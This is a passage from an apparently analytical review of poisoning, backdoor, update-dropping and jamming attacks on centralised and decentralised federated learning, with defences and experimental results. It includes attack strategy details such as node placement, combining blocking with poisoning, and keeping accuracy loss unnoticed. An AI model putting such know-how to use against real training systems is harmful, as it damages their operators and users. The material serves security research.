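The attack has its own weaknesses. Most of the experiments simulate small federations in which every client takes part in each round. Mouri and colleagues describe the members of such federations as well-protected organisations and say breaching several would be extremely difficult. They also simulated 50,000 devices, with 500 taking part in each round, and the attack again outperformed the alternatives in nearly every case. But each device takes part only once in 100 rounds on average, so if the server sends the model only to the selected clients, a device will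 have almost no history from which to calculate μ.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

To control a fifth of the devices, an attacker would have to compromise 10,000 out of 50,000, or 200,000 out of a million. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in 2022 that attacks on this scale were impractical and that plain averaging protected real systems well enough. Mouri and colleagues disagree, arguing that the main obstacle is coordinating the devices and that malware can remove it by acting independently on each one. They describe a hypothetical attack on Google's Gboard in which malware detects that a phone is taking part in training and rewrites its update. Past Android malware such as Triada and Joker makes infection plausible, but it is not evidence that an attacker could infect a fifth of the phones in one training task.

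Registering fake clients would be easier than compromising real ones if the server does not verify clients. On MNIST, an earlier fake-client attack reduced accuracy by 85 percentage points under plain averaging with 20% fake clients, but by only about five points under the median or the trimmed mean.

Khan and colleagues tested how the share of malicious users affects an attack on a large system. They trained a language model on posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, with 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds. An attack by 20% of the users did serious damage. In one place they report that the attack had no effect below 5%, and in another that it had none below 2%, which would still be nearly 7,000 users.

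This is useful evidence, but it does not show that plain averaging is safe. Khan and colleagues used the weaker of the two attacks they had compared on FashionMNIST, although they criticise other researchers for testing against weak attacks. Their server also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the size of recent updates, so a very large update may have less effect than under the averaging formula above. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr co-wrote both this paper and the 2022 paper, so the two findings are not fully independent.

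Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, took a similar approach to backdoors. They simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server picked ten at random each round. The clients had uneven data, different computing power and unreliable connections, and the attackers did not boost their updates. They ran six attacks on image, text and tabular data and averaged success over the last tenth of the rounds, because a single round can be misleading.

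Under idealised conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack remained effective while three others did much worse. On Purchase100, also tabular, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients succeeded at one proportion of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary data collapsed at that proportion too, so an operator would probably have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger.

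Random selection explains part of this. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients each round, an attacker would have to control about 70 of them to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. The chance that the server picks a given client five rounds in a row is one in 100,000. Many earlier attacks were designed on the assumption that malicious clients could take part whenever the attacker needed them.

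The ban on boosting may make the threat look smaller than it is. Chen and colleagues justify the ban by pointing out that boosting can noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy and that most industrial platforms do not use secure aggregation, so the server could inspect each update. But the server may not do so, and only three of the 14 platforms they list include robust aggregation such as Krum. An attacker facing one of the others might reasonably risk boosting.

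The optimistic and pessimistic studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they test different things. XFED's strongest results come from untargeted attacks with 20% of clients malicious, though on MNIST it defeated five of the newer defences at 5%. Chen and colleagues omit their untargeted results, so their paper includes no test of an attack like XFED under their practical conditions. The sceptics are more convincing about phone networks with millions of users, because nobody has shown how an attacker would gain control of even a few percent of the clients. Their argument is much weaker for a small federation. One compromised hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round, like the malicious client in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments.

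None of these studies tests fine-tuning of large language models. Chen and colleagues' text experiments use two classification datasets, and the Stack Overflow model is a small recurrent network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

### Poisoning compared with dropping

| | Dropping updates | Sending false updates |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A position on the network path of the target clients, and the global model | Control of one or more real or fake clients |
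| When the attacker can act | Whenever a target client takes part | Only when the server selects a malicious client |
| What the server can notice | Missing updates, which look like ordinary dropouts | Updates of unusual size or direction, unless secure aggregation hides them |
| After the attack stops | The model can learn the class once the target clients' updates arrive again | Honest updates can repair the damage |
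| Effect of clipping | None | Stops boosting beyond the limit, but small false updates still get through |

Poisoning may be easier to start than a network attack, particularly where anyone can join, but it leaves evidence because the server receives every false update and can store it for later examination. If a network attacker blocks an update, the server has only a record of which clients failed to respond.

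The effects of either attack are unlikely to last if training continues normally afterwards. The poisoner therefore has to be selected late in training, which it cannot control. The network attacker has an advantage because it has nothing to block in a round without target clients.

Clipping applies the same size limit to every update, so a poisoner can no longer outweigh many honest clients by sending one enormous update. The result then depends more on how many clients pull the model in each direction, and a network attacker can reduce the number of honest clients taking part.

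## How dropping and poisoning add up

An attacker who controls both clients and part of the network can send false updates and block the honest ones that would correct them. Severi and colleagues conclude that poisoning from a few clients amplifies the dropping attack. This is a modest claim, since two attacks usually do more harm than one. A stronger claim is that the two attacks together do more damage than their separate effects combined. If so, showing that a system can tolerate each attack alone doesn't show that it can tolerate both.

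### Removing the clients that correct the poison

In Severi and colleagues' joint attack, each poisoning client holds the same mix of data as a target client, but the attacker relabels the target-class examples as another class. The client trains on this data and multiplies its update by ten. Severi's doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (2024), describes the poisoning clients as additional, which suggests that the honest target clients all stay in the training.

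Suppose there are five poisoning clients and 15 honest target clients. A quarter of the clients that hold target-class examples then give them the wrong label. If the attacker blocks ten of the 15 honest clients, five honest and five poisoning clients remain, so the share rises to half. (If the attacker had instead taken over five of the 15 target clients, only ten honest ones would be left, and blocking those ten would leave nobody to contradict the poison.)

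Blocking also creates more rounds in which no update from an honest target client counteracts the poison. With ten of 60 clients selected per round, about 4% of rounds include none of the 15 honest target clients. If only five of them can get an update through, the share of rounds without any of their updates rises to 39%.

Dropping updates also gives each remaining update more weight, because the server divides by the number it receives. Blocking ten of 60 clients removes an average of 1.7 updates per round, which increases the weight of each remaining update by about 20%. With a learning rate of 0.25, an attacker needs a boosting factor of 40 to replace the whole model when ten updates arrive, but only 32 when eight do. The effect is fairly small and strengthens the remaining honest updates as much as the poisoned ones. It disappears if the server divides by the number of clients it selected.

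### The malicious share of participants

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* gives the malicious share of participants as b·p_B / (b·p_B + (n − b)·p_H), where b of the n clients are malicious, p_B is the chance that a malicious client takes part, and p_H is the chance that an honest one does. The attacker can increase this share by raising p_B or lowering p_H, and the formula can be used to compare the two methods.

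Of the n = 20 clients with target-class examples, b = 5 are malicious. Blocking ten of the 15 honest ones cuts the honest clients' average participation to a third, so by the formula the malicious share rises from 25% to 5/(5 + 15/3), or 50%. Among all 60 clients, the same attack raises the malicious share only from 8.3% to 10%. A server that tracked only the overall share of suspicious clients would therefore detect little change, even though the malicious share had doubled among clients with target-class examples.

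Tolpegin and colleagues raised p_B to test the effect of availability. From round 75, when the malicious clients began relabelling their data, each of the five places in a round had a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 of going to a malicious client. The damage grew with availability when at least 10% of the 50 clients were malicious. Availability made little difference when fewer were malicious, because two malicious clients, for example, can fill at most two of the five places however often they are available.

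A network attacker would find it hard to produce the same shift by blocking honest clients. With five malicious clients in 50, a malicious share of 60% means that malicious clients take part 13.5 times as often as honest ones, so the attacker would have to block about 93% of honest updates. Tolpegin and colleagues distributed their data evenly, so every honest client helped to correct the false labels. In Severi and colleagues' experiments, only the 15 target clients can do this, so the attacker has to block only those. The combined attack therefore requires much less blocking when a few clients hold most of the data for one class.

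Tolpegin and colleagues also found that when a round included three or four more malicious clients than the previous one, accuracy on the relabelled class could fall by 40 or even 60 percentage points. It rose by similar amounts when the number of malicious clients dropped. A joint attacker would probably have to keep blocking honest clients until training ended, because a few rounds with a larger share of honest clients can repair much of the damage.

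Blocking honest clients could also weaken robust aggregation rules. The usual guarantee for Krum requires at least 2f + 3 participants when f of them are malicious. With three malicious participants, the minimum is nine, so the guarantee holds for a group of ten. If the attacker blocks two honest clients, only eight participants remain and the guarantee no longer holds. *Temporal Exposure* points out that the poisoning may still fail without it.

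The paper's simulations show how often this might happen by chance. With 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, and an aggregation rule that tolerates less than 33%, more than 21% of rounds exceeded that limit when each client had a 2% chance of taking part. In another simulation, malicious clients sent reversed updates to a server that used the median. The error settled at about 0.01 when 3% of clients took part in an average round, but fell below 0.001 when 30% did. These simulations followed a set of parameters towards a known correct value instead of training a classifier, and clients dropped out at random. A network attacker who chose which clients to block could presumably do more damage, but Severi and colleagues did not test their joint attacks on a server that uses Krum or the median.

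### What would count as compounding

Let a_0 be target accuracy without an attack, a_D the accuracy with dropping alone, and a_P the accuracy with poisoning alone. If the losses in percentage points simply add up, the combined attack should leave

a_D + a_P − a_0

If each attack instead removes a fixed proportion of whatever accuracy is there, the combined attack should leave

a_D × a_P / a_0

If two attacks each cut accuracy from 80% to 40% alone, the additive prediction for both together is 0% and the proportional prediction is 20%. The additive prediction is never higher than the proportional one, so accuracy clearly below the additive prediction is a stronger sign of compounding than accuracy below only the proportional one. Accuracy well above both predictions would mean that the attacks interfere with each other, which can happen in systems without a central server.

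The two attacks can appear to compound in their effect on accuracy even when their effects on the model's parameters only add up. In the earlier illustration, each of 15 target clients raises the model's score for the class by 4, and each of 45 other clients lowers it by 1. The total is +15, and the model learns the class. Blocking three target clients reduces the total to +3, as does adding three poisoning clients that each lower the score by 4. Under either attack alone, the model still learns the class, but slowly. With both attacks, the total is −9, and the model unlearns the class.

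Here the combined attack does disproportionate damage because it pushes the class past a tipping point. If dropping alone had done that, poisoning would have had little accuracy left to remove. Whether an experiment shows compounding may therefore depend on how close the class was to that point before the attack, as well as on how the two attacks interact.

### A direct test on handwritten digits

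A test for compounding requires four results: no attack, dropping alone, poisoning alone, and both together. Severi and colleagues give all four for class 0 of EMNIST, with 15 target clients and a clipping limit of 1. The attacker in their example reads every update, blocks seven clients and controls seven others. Severi's thesis adds a second example, in which the attacker has perfect knowledge of the target clients.

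| Target accuracy after 100 rounds | Plaintext | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 80% |
| Seven clients blocked | 59% | 53% |
| Seven poisoning clients | 66% | 57% |
| Both | 40% | 37% |
| Additive prediction | 45% | 30% |
| Proportional prediction | 49% | 38% |

In the plaintext example, the combined attack did five points more damage than the additive prediction and nine more than the proportional one. With perfect knowledge, it did less damage than the additive prediction and about as much as the proportional one.

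Even the small excess may be due to chance. Poisoning alone should have the same effect in both examples, because the attacker blocks no clients and its knowledge of the target clients makes no difference. Yet accuracy was 66% in one and 57% in the other. Unless the experiments differed in some other way, this nine-point gap, which is as large as the biggest excess in the table, suggests roughly how much an average of four runs can vary. If we use the average of the two figures, 61.5%, the additive prediction for the plaintext example becomes 40.5%, half a point above the observed 40%.

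Severi and colleagues do not give confidence intervals. The interval for a test of compounding would be wide, because the additive comparison combines four averages, each with its own error. If these errors are independent and about equal, the comparison's error is twice that of any one average.

The combined attack also uses 14 clients, whereas each single attack uses seven. For an attacker who can choose, it would be more useful to know whether seven blocked and seven poisoning clients do more damage than 14 of one kind. In the plaintext experiments without clipping, blocking ten clients left target accuracy at 50% and blocking 15 left it at 2%. A straight line between these results suggests about 12% for 14 blocked clients, far below the 40% that the mixed attack left. On this rough estimate, an attacker who could identify all the target clients would do better to spend the whole budget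 on dropping. (In practice the two kinds of client have different costs, and an attacker may simply run out of clients it can reach.)

Poisoning is more valuable when encryption lets the attacker see only which clients take part, because it doesn't require the attacker to work out which of them hold the target class. On EMNIST, such an attacker could block 15 clients and still leave accuracy at 71%, because many of them did not hold the target class. Blocking 10 clients and poisoning with 10 others left it at 44%, even with clipping.

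Without clipping, dropping adds little to poisoning. Severi and colleagues varied the numbers of blocked and poisoning clients and found that poisoning was more effective than dropping, even when the attacker had perfect knowledge of the target clients. A few poisoning clients were enough to severely reduce the model's accuracy on the target class. Whether the two attacks compound therefore matters mainly for servers that clip.

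### Better targeting, with and without poison

Comparing the plaintext and encrypted settings indirectly tests whether dropping and poisoning compound, without needing a result for poisoning alone. The poisoning clients behave the same way in both settings, but in the plaintext setting the attacker can read the updates and so chooses better clients to block. If the attacks compound, this better targeting should do more damage with poisoning than without it.

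Severi and colleagues ran this comparison on EMNIST with 9, 12 and 15 target clients. They blocked two-thirds as many clients (6, 8 and 10) and used the same number of poisoning clients. The table shows the final target accuracy averaged over classes 0, 1 and 9.

| Target clients | Dropping, encrypted | Dropping, plaintext | Both with clipping, encrypted | Both with clipping, plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
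| 9 | 58% | 20% | 39% | 4% |
| 12 | 72% | 40% | 35% | 5% |
| 15 | 76% | 56% | 42% | 9% |

With 15 target clients, better targeting lowered accuracy by 20 points without poisoning and by 33 points with it. The effect was larger with poisoning for each of the three digits. With 9 or 12 target clients, better targeting lowered accuracy by about the same number of points with or without poisoning. But the combined plaintext attack left accuracy at only 4% or 5% in those cases, so it could not have fallen much further.

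The pattern is clearer in proportional terms. Without poisoning, better targeting removed 26% of the surviving accuracy with 15 target clients, 45% with 12, and 66% with nine. With poisoning, it removed 79% to 91%. The proportional loss was larger with poisoning in all nine combinations of digit and number of target clients.

This is better evidence of compounding than the direct test, but clipping could also explain it. The server did not clip updates when clients were only dropped, but it did in the combined attack. If clipping shrinks the honest updates that teach the model the target class, blocking some of them could do more damage even without poison. The direct test gives slight support for this, since blocking seven clients with clipping left accuracy at 59%, while the unclipped results for five and ten blocked clients suggest about 64%. A full set of dropping results with clipping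 would show how much of the difference comes from the poison.

### Three datasets under encryption

Most deployments encrypt their traffic, so the combined results in the encrypted setting are the most relevant to practice. The next table gives final target accuracy after 100 rounds on EMNIST and 300 on the other two datasets. Each dataset has 15 target clients. The attacker blocks ten clients and controls ten on EMNIST, and blocks five and controls five on the others.

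| Dataset | Class | No attack | Dropping | Both | Both, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0 | 80% | 76% | 0% | 44% |
| | 1 | 96% | 94% | 0% | 48% |
| | 9 | 75% | 58% | 1% | 35% |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 47% | 39% | 2% | 36% |
| | 1 | 95% | 94% | 3% | 81% |
| | 9 | 87% | 82% | 5% | 59% |
| DBPedia | 0 | 54% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| | 1 | 87% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| | 9 | 60% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

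Without clipping, the combined attack left no class with accuracy above 5%. Accuracy was much higher under dropping alone, but this difference is weak evidence that the attacks reinforce each other, because boosted poisoning may have achieved nearly the same result by itself. The unclipped results apply to a server that uses basic secure aggregation, because it cannot clip.

The three datasets behave differently under clipping. On EMNIST, dropping alone barely reduced accuracy on classes 0 and 1, so most of the accuracy loss there probably comes from the poisoning. When communication was encrypted, the attacker had identified too few target clients for dropping to contribute much.

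On FashionMNIST, clipping removed most of the poisoning's effect on T-shirts (class 0). Accuracy was 39% with dropping alone and 36% with both attacks. In the plaintext setting, it was 36% with dropping alone and 38% with both, so there is no sign that the clipped poison affected this class. Adding the poison lowered accuracy from 82% to 59% for ankle boots (class 9) and, less sharply, from 94% to 81% for trousers (class 1). All three classes faced the same number of attackers and the same clipping limit, so the results can depend heavily on the choice of class.

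Severi and colleagues' most striking result is on DBPedia, where the combined attack reduced accuracy on every class to zero despite clipping. In their main plaintext example, however, dropping had already reduced accuracy on class 1 to 17%, so poisoning had to remove only 17 more points to reach zero. If poisoning alone would have lowered accuracy by at least 17 points, adding the two effects would also predict zero, and we couldn't tell from this result whether the attacks compound or simply add.

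The halfway results are more informative because accuracy had not yet reached zero. After 150 rounds under encryption, accuracy on class 1 of DBPedia was 77% without an attack, 39% with dropping, and 7% with both attacks and clipping. Poisoning accounted for the further 32-point loss. This result would match the additive prediction if poisoning alone had left accuracy at 45%, and the proportional prediction if it had left about 14%. Poisoning was not tested alone on this dataset, so neither prediction can be ruled out.

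### What happens to overall accuracy

The combined attack remains targeted. Without clipping, it lowered overall accuracy under encryption by 8 to 11 points on EMNIST, 5 to 9 on FashionMNIST and 4 to 7 on DBPedia. These losses are close to what the collapse of one class alone would cause.

Clipping makes the attack weaker but harder to notice. On EMNIST, overall accuracy fell by only 4 to 7 points, although target accuracy still fell by 36 to 48. On FashionMNIST, overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. An operator would see overall accuracy fall from 85% to 82%, while the share of ankle boots the model recognised fell from 87% to 59%. On DBPedia, clipping left target accuracy at zero and changed final overall accuracy by at most 1 point.

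The small changes in overall accuracy also suggest that blocking the wrong clients and adding poison do not combine to damage the other classes. An attacker could probably increase the size of either attack somewhat before accuracy on those classes fell. But Severi and colleagues do not report accuracy for each of the nine or 13 other classes, so small gains elsewhere could offset a moderate loss in one of them.

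### Early and late rounds

When Severi and colleagues stopped training on EMNIST after 50 rounds instead of 100, dropping appeared more effective than poisoning. They suggest that dropping delays the examples a model needs early in training to begin learning the target class. By round 100, the difference had narrowed. Poisoning without clipping was very damaging even after 50 rounds, so dropping presumably has the advantage only when the server clips.

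This explanation fits an attacker who starts dropping at or near the beginning. It fits the encrypted attacker less well, who waits until round 30, because by then the model has already received many of its early examples. On class 0 of EMNIST with 15 target clients, accuracy at round 50 was 65% without an attack and 60% with encrypted dropping.

With clipping, accuracy on the target class can rise or fall as training continues. In the combined encrypted attack on EMNIST with nine target clients, accuracy on class 1 was 24% after 50 rounds but recovered to 52% by round 100, so the model was still learning the digit, only more slowly. With 15 target clients, accuracy on the same class fell from 60% to 48% between those rounds. The larger group of target clients had helped the model learn the digit early, but there were also ten poisoning clients instead of six.

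On FashionMNIST, the combined attack kept lowering accuracy on ankle boots late in training, from 77% at round 150 to 59% at round 300. With dropping alone, accuracy fell only from 85% to 82% over the same rounds. The effect of clipped updates can evidently build up over many rounds, so longer training could help the attacker. On EMNIST with nine target clients, longer training instead helped the model recover.

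Tolpegin and colleagues found that poisoning in the last few rounds had the most influence on the final model. Together with the advantage of early dropping, this suggests that an attacker with limited resources might block clients first and poison later. It would also avoid sending suspicious updates for most of training. But accuracy on the target class can recover once honest updates arrive again, so the attacker might still need to block those clients while poisoning. Neither study tests such a schedule.

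The two attacks could also interfere with each other at the identification stage. Under encryption, the attacker gives every participant in a round the same score. If a poisoning client makes the model worse at the target class, honest target clients in that round also get a lower score, and the attacker may fail to identify them. An attacker coordinating both attacks could avoid this by ignoring the rounds its own clients took part in, or by waiting to poison until it had ranked the other clients.

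### Poisoning when the attacker sees only some clients

An attacker with a limited view of the network can find fewer clients worth blocking, but this limit doesn't affect its poisoning clients. Poisoning might therefore be most useful to such an attacker.

Severi and colleagues tested this on T-shirts in FashionMNIST, with ten blocked clients and ten poisoning ones. They varied the number of visible clients from 10 to 60 and how likely these were to include target clients. Adding poisoning always lowered accuracy further. This suggests that an attacker with a poor position on the network can make up for it by controlling clients.

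It is less clear whether dropping contributed much to the combined result. Severi and colleagues do not mention clipping in this test. If the server did not clip updates, ten poisoning clients could probably have ruined accuracy on the class without any blocking, since blocking five clients and poisoning with five had already cut it to 2% with full visibility. With clipping, five poisoning clients made almost no difference to this class, so the same test with clipping might have turned out very differently.

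### Why the datasets are hard to rank

With encryption and clipping, the combined attack lowered target accuracy most on DBPedia, by an average of 67 points, compared with 41 on EMNIST and 18 on FashionMNIST. But poisoning added most to the effect of dropping on EMNIST, where accuracy was on average 34 points lower with both attacks than with dropping alone, compared with 15 points on DBPedia and 13 on FashionMNIST.

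DBPedia scores low on this second measure because dropping left little accuracy for poisoning to remove. On class 0, for example, poisoning could have removed at most 12 points, compared with 76 on EMNIST. Measuring the proportion of the remaining accuracy that poisoning removed only partly avoids this problem, because that proportion is already 100% for every DBPedia class and would be the same for any stronger attack.

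The tests that cover all three datasets do not include poisoning alone, so the additive and proportional predictions cannot be calculated for FashionMNIST or DBPedia. The direct test on EMNIST cannot replace the missing results, because it used seven poisoning clients among about 100 on a dataset where one class behaves differently from another.

The size of the attack also differs between datasets. On EMNIST, the attacker blocks two-thirds as many clients as hold the target class and uses the same number for poisoning. On the other datasets, it uses only a third as many as hold the class. EMNIST training has 100 clients and 100 rounds, so each poisoning client takes part about ten times, and ten of them send around 100 poisoned updates. Training on the other datasets has 60 clients and 300 rounds, so each poisoning client takes part about 50 times, and five of them send around 250. The attack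 with fewer poisoning clients therefore sends more poisoned updates in total, though slightly fewer per round on average.

FashionMNIST and DBPedia are easier to compare with each other because their experiments used the same numbers of clients, target clients, attackers and rounds, and the target class made up the same share of each target client's data. DBPedia lost much more accuracy in every class, both with dropping alone and with the clipped combined attack. However, the experiments also differed in the number of examples per client, the model and the optimiser. Separating the effects of these differences from that of the dataset would require an experiment that matches the number of examples, runs poisoning alone with clipping, and keeps the attacks small enough that accuracy stays well above zero.

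## Attacks when there is no central server

Decentralised federated learning has no central server. Each client, usually called a node in this setting, trains a model on its own data, sends the model to its neighbours, and averages the models it receives with its own. The method suits vehicles and sensors that may be out of range of any fixed station, and training continues when one machine fails. Each node keeps its own version of the model rather than sharing a global one, so most studies report accuracy averaged over the nodes.

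The nodes and the links between them form a graph. A node's model can influence distant nodes because its neighbours mix it into their own models, which they pass on in the next round.

### A false model in a network of four nodes

Suppose nodes A, B, C and D are linked in a line, in that order. The correct value of a parameter is 0, and every honest node starts there. A is malicious and sends 27 in every round.

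Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use a common rule for the averaging. The weight on a link is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of neighbours of whichever end has more, and each node gives the remaining weight to its own model. On this line every link has a weight of 1/3. B and C give their own models a weight of 1/3, and D gives its own 2/3. Leaving out any further training, the honest nodes then hold these values:

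| Round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 1 |

The false value takes three rounds to reach D, and the honest nodes' average is then 6.7. If B were malicious instead of A, the other three would hold 19, 14 and 6 after three rounds, an average of 13. An attacker at B does nearly twice the damage with the same false value, because B has two neighbours and is closer to D.

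Cutting the link between C and D isolates D, so the false value never reaches it, but D also learns nothing from the data at B and C. If A is malicious and the link between B and C is cut instead, C and D stay at 0, but B averages its model only with A's and reaches 23.6 after three rounds instead of 14. The average across the honest nodes is then 7.9, slightly worse than without the cut. Over many more rounds, though, every honest node in the uncut network would approach 27, while the honest average in the cut network could never exceed 9.

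Gabrielli and Tolomei point out that a malicious client's position does not matter when there is a server, because the server puts every client one step from every other. When clients are connected in a graph instead, position matters for both malicious clients and network attackers. A model blocked on one link may still arrive by another route, so a network attacker has to find links that the model cannot bypass.

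### Where to place malicious nodes

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) tested backdoors on three kinds of 60-node graph. Three of the researchers also worked on Severi and colleagues' study.

| Graph | Structure | Links | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Erdős–Rényi) | Every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link | 166 | 5.5 |
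| Small-world (Watts–Strogatz) | Mostly local links, with some long shortcuts | 360 | 12 |
| Scale-free (Barabási–Albert) | A few hubs have very many links | 576 | 19.2 |

In most of the tests, the attacker controlled three nodes, or 5% of the total. Half of the data on these nodes carried the trigger, and the nodes multiplied their updates by ten. The attacker chose the nodes at random or by importance, for example those with the most neighbours or the highest PageRank, a score that is high for nodes with links from other high-scoring nodes.

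On the small-world graph, when the model had reached 90% to 93% accuracy on ordinary digits, the backdoor was generally about twice as successful from well-connected nodes as from random ones. By 97% accuracy, it was highly successful wherever the attacker's nodes were. Using well-connected nodes therefore made the attack faster, which matters most if training stops early.

Syros and colleagues conclude that the scale-free graph is the most vulnerable because of its hubs. But it also had more than three times as many links as the random graph, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hubs from the effect of the extra links. Within 200 rounds, the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time on all three graphs.

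They also tested an attacker who could see and choose from only 20% of the nodes, all within three links of a random starting point. The backdoor eventually succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% for an attacker who saw the whole graph. This is weak evidence that the attacker needs little visibility, because even random placement worked well by then. Earlier in training, with evenly distributed data, the attacker who saw the whole graph did consistently better.

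Hubs may be close together and influence the same nodes, so they are not always the best places for an attacker to use. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) proposes spreading malicious nodes out. The method gives each node a region of its nearest nodes and picks malicious nodes whose regions overlap as little as possible. A second version can then move each malicious node to a more central neighbour.

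The experiments used five malicious nodes among 25 learning to classify clothing. On geometric graphs, where devices within a certain distance of each other are linked, the two versions reduced final accuracy to 20.6% and 19.9%. Random placement reduced it to 21.4%, and choosing the most central nodes reduced it only to 34.3%. On a sparse graph with hubs, choosing the most central nodes worked best, reducing accuracy to 19.3%. Placement hardly mattered on random graphs, where most nodes have similar positions.

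Gabrielli and Tolomei replace these rules of thumb with a score for the whole set of malicious nodes:

Φ = (1/|H|) · Σ (W^t)_ik, summed over honest nodes i, malicious nodes k and rounds t = 1 to T

W is the table of averaging weights, H is the set of honest nodes, and (W^t)_ik is the weight with which node k's model reaches node i after t rounds. For three rounds on the line of four nodes, the score is 0.43 if A is malicious and 0.68 if B is. An attacker can calculate the score without training a model. The attacker builds the set of malicious nodes one at a time, always adding the node that raises the score most, and can then try swapping nodes.

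They tested this on six kinds of graph, with five malicious nodes out of 50. Nodes in every graph had four to five neighbours on average, which avoids the problem of unequal density. The table shows how often a backdoor in MNIST digits succeeded at the honest nodes after 30 rounds. The last column gives the method's result with or without swaps, whichever was better.

| Graph | Random placement | Most neighbours | Spread out | Highest score |
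|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Core and periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Communities of unequal nodes | 27.2% | 56.0% | 29.7% | 64.7% |
| Geometric | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 49.5% |
| Ring of small groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Dragonfly (densely linked groups) | 41.4% | 39.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |

Choosing the nodes with the most neighbours works well on graphs with hubs or a dense core, but no better than choosing at random on the other three. Placement matters least on the last two graphs, where every part of the network looks much the same.

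The placement of malicious nodes can also make a defence look better than it is. In BALANCE, a node accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the node's own. With four malicious nodes out of 20 in the positions used in BALANCE's original evaluation, a backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on a random graph and 16.0% on a ring. When Gabrielli and Tolomei changed only the positions, the figures rose to 99.8% and 82.4%. Their attacker knows the whole graph, which never changes, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what an attacker could expect among moving vehicles.

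### Two clipping limits

Without a central server, each node has to run its own defense. Syros and colleagues found that the trimmed mean, with one value removed from each end, did not stop their backdoor at all. Clipping every update to a maximum norm of 0.25 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40%, but it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy. The attack still succeeded when the clipping limit was higher.

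Applying the same size limit to every update also shrinks what a node learns from its own data, which it has reason to trust. Syros and colleagues therefore limit each neighbour's update to 0.1 and the node's own to 1. If each node has 12 neighbours, their updates can add up to at most 1.2, about as much as the node's own update can contribute.

With six of 60 nodes malicious, the backdoor's success fell to zero after 200 rounds and accuracy reached 96%. The backdoor's success also fell to zero with three malicious nodes and unevenly distributed data. On CIFAR-10, however, the nodes' models started so far apart that clipping could keep them from converging. Syros and colleagues had to skip clipping for about the first 50 rounds, and lower clipping limits after that reduced accuracy. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. The defence also does not help a node that never receives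 its neighbours' models.

### Cutting the network apart

In *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023) tested jamming without poisoning. The nodes learned to distinguish BPSK from QPSK signals, the same task Shi and Sagduyu had used with a server. The attacker could block about a quarter of the links in most of the networks.

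The attack first blocks the links in a minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose removal splits the network. If it can block more links, it then blocks those to nodes with few neighbours, since these are the easiest to isolate. A simpler version skips the cut and chooses links using only the number of neighbours. The two versions gave the same or nearly the same results, so an attacker would gain little from the longer calculation.

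Shi and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. One can block any link in both directions. The other has two jammers with limited range, but it can block each direction separately, and can block up to twice as many one-way links as the first can block two-way links. The table shows average accuracy across the nodes for the version that starts with a minimum cut.

| Network | No attack | Any link, selected | Any link, random | Limited range, selected | Limited range, random | All links blocked |
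|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 nodes | 94.9% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 76.8% | 93.0% | 72.0% |
| Line, 5 nodes | 88.2% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 70.4% | 88.2% | 70.1% |
| Star, 9 nodes | 84.3% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 64.1% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| Ring, 16 nodes | 84.1% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 71.0% | 63.7% |
| Grid, 25 nodes | 85.1% | 81.8% | 84.9% | 68.0% | 71.9% | 66.5% |

The limited-range attacker did more damage because it could use its budget on one direction. To stop a node from learning from others, an attacker only has to block what the node receives. The node then keeps sending out a model trained only on its own data, much like a client in a system with a server when its downlink is jammed. This may be why jamming part of the star left accuracy at 64.1%, while jamming every link left it at 80.4%.

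On the line network, the selected attack did worse than a random one when it could block any link. It cut off the two end nodes but left the three in the middle connected. Isolating the nodes with the fewest neighbours is therefore not always the best use of the attack budget. Average accuracy can also hide severe damage to a single node. On the random network, blocking links at random barely changed average accuracy, but the worst node's accuracy fell from 94% to 54.7%, little better than guessing.

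### Jamming and poisoning vehicles together

Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, combined the two attacks. They used a simulated dataset of the safety messages that vehicles broadcast, which include position, speed and heading. The vehicles learned to tell ordinary messages from malicious ones that flood the network. Of the 100 vehicles, 94 had data, each with 86 to 2,514 training examples. Links appeared and disappeared as the vehicles moved.

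Average accuracy was 80.0% without an attack and 68.1% when every vehicle trained alone, as happens when every node is jammed. A vehicle's accuracy correlated more strongly with the average size of the connected group it belonged to (0.58) than with the amount of training data it had (0.44).

Demir and colleagues jammed the nodes that had been most accurate in normal decentralised training. Jamming ten of them barely changed average accuracy, but jamming 50 reduced it to 74.1%. To poison the network, they flipped labels at the nodes that had been most accurate when training alone. The table shows average accuracy when the attacker flipped every label at the poisoned nodes.

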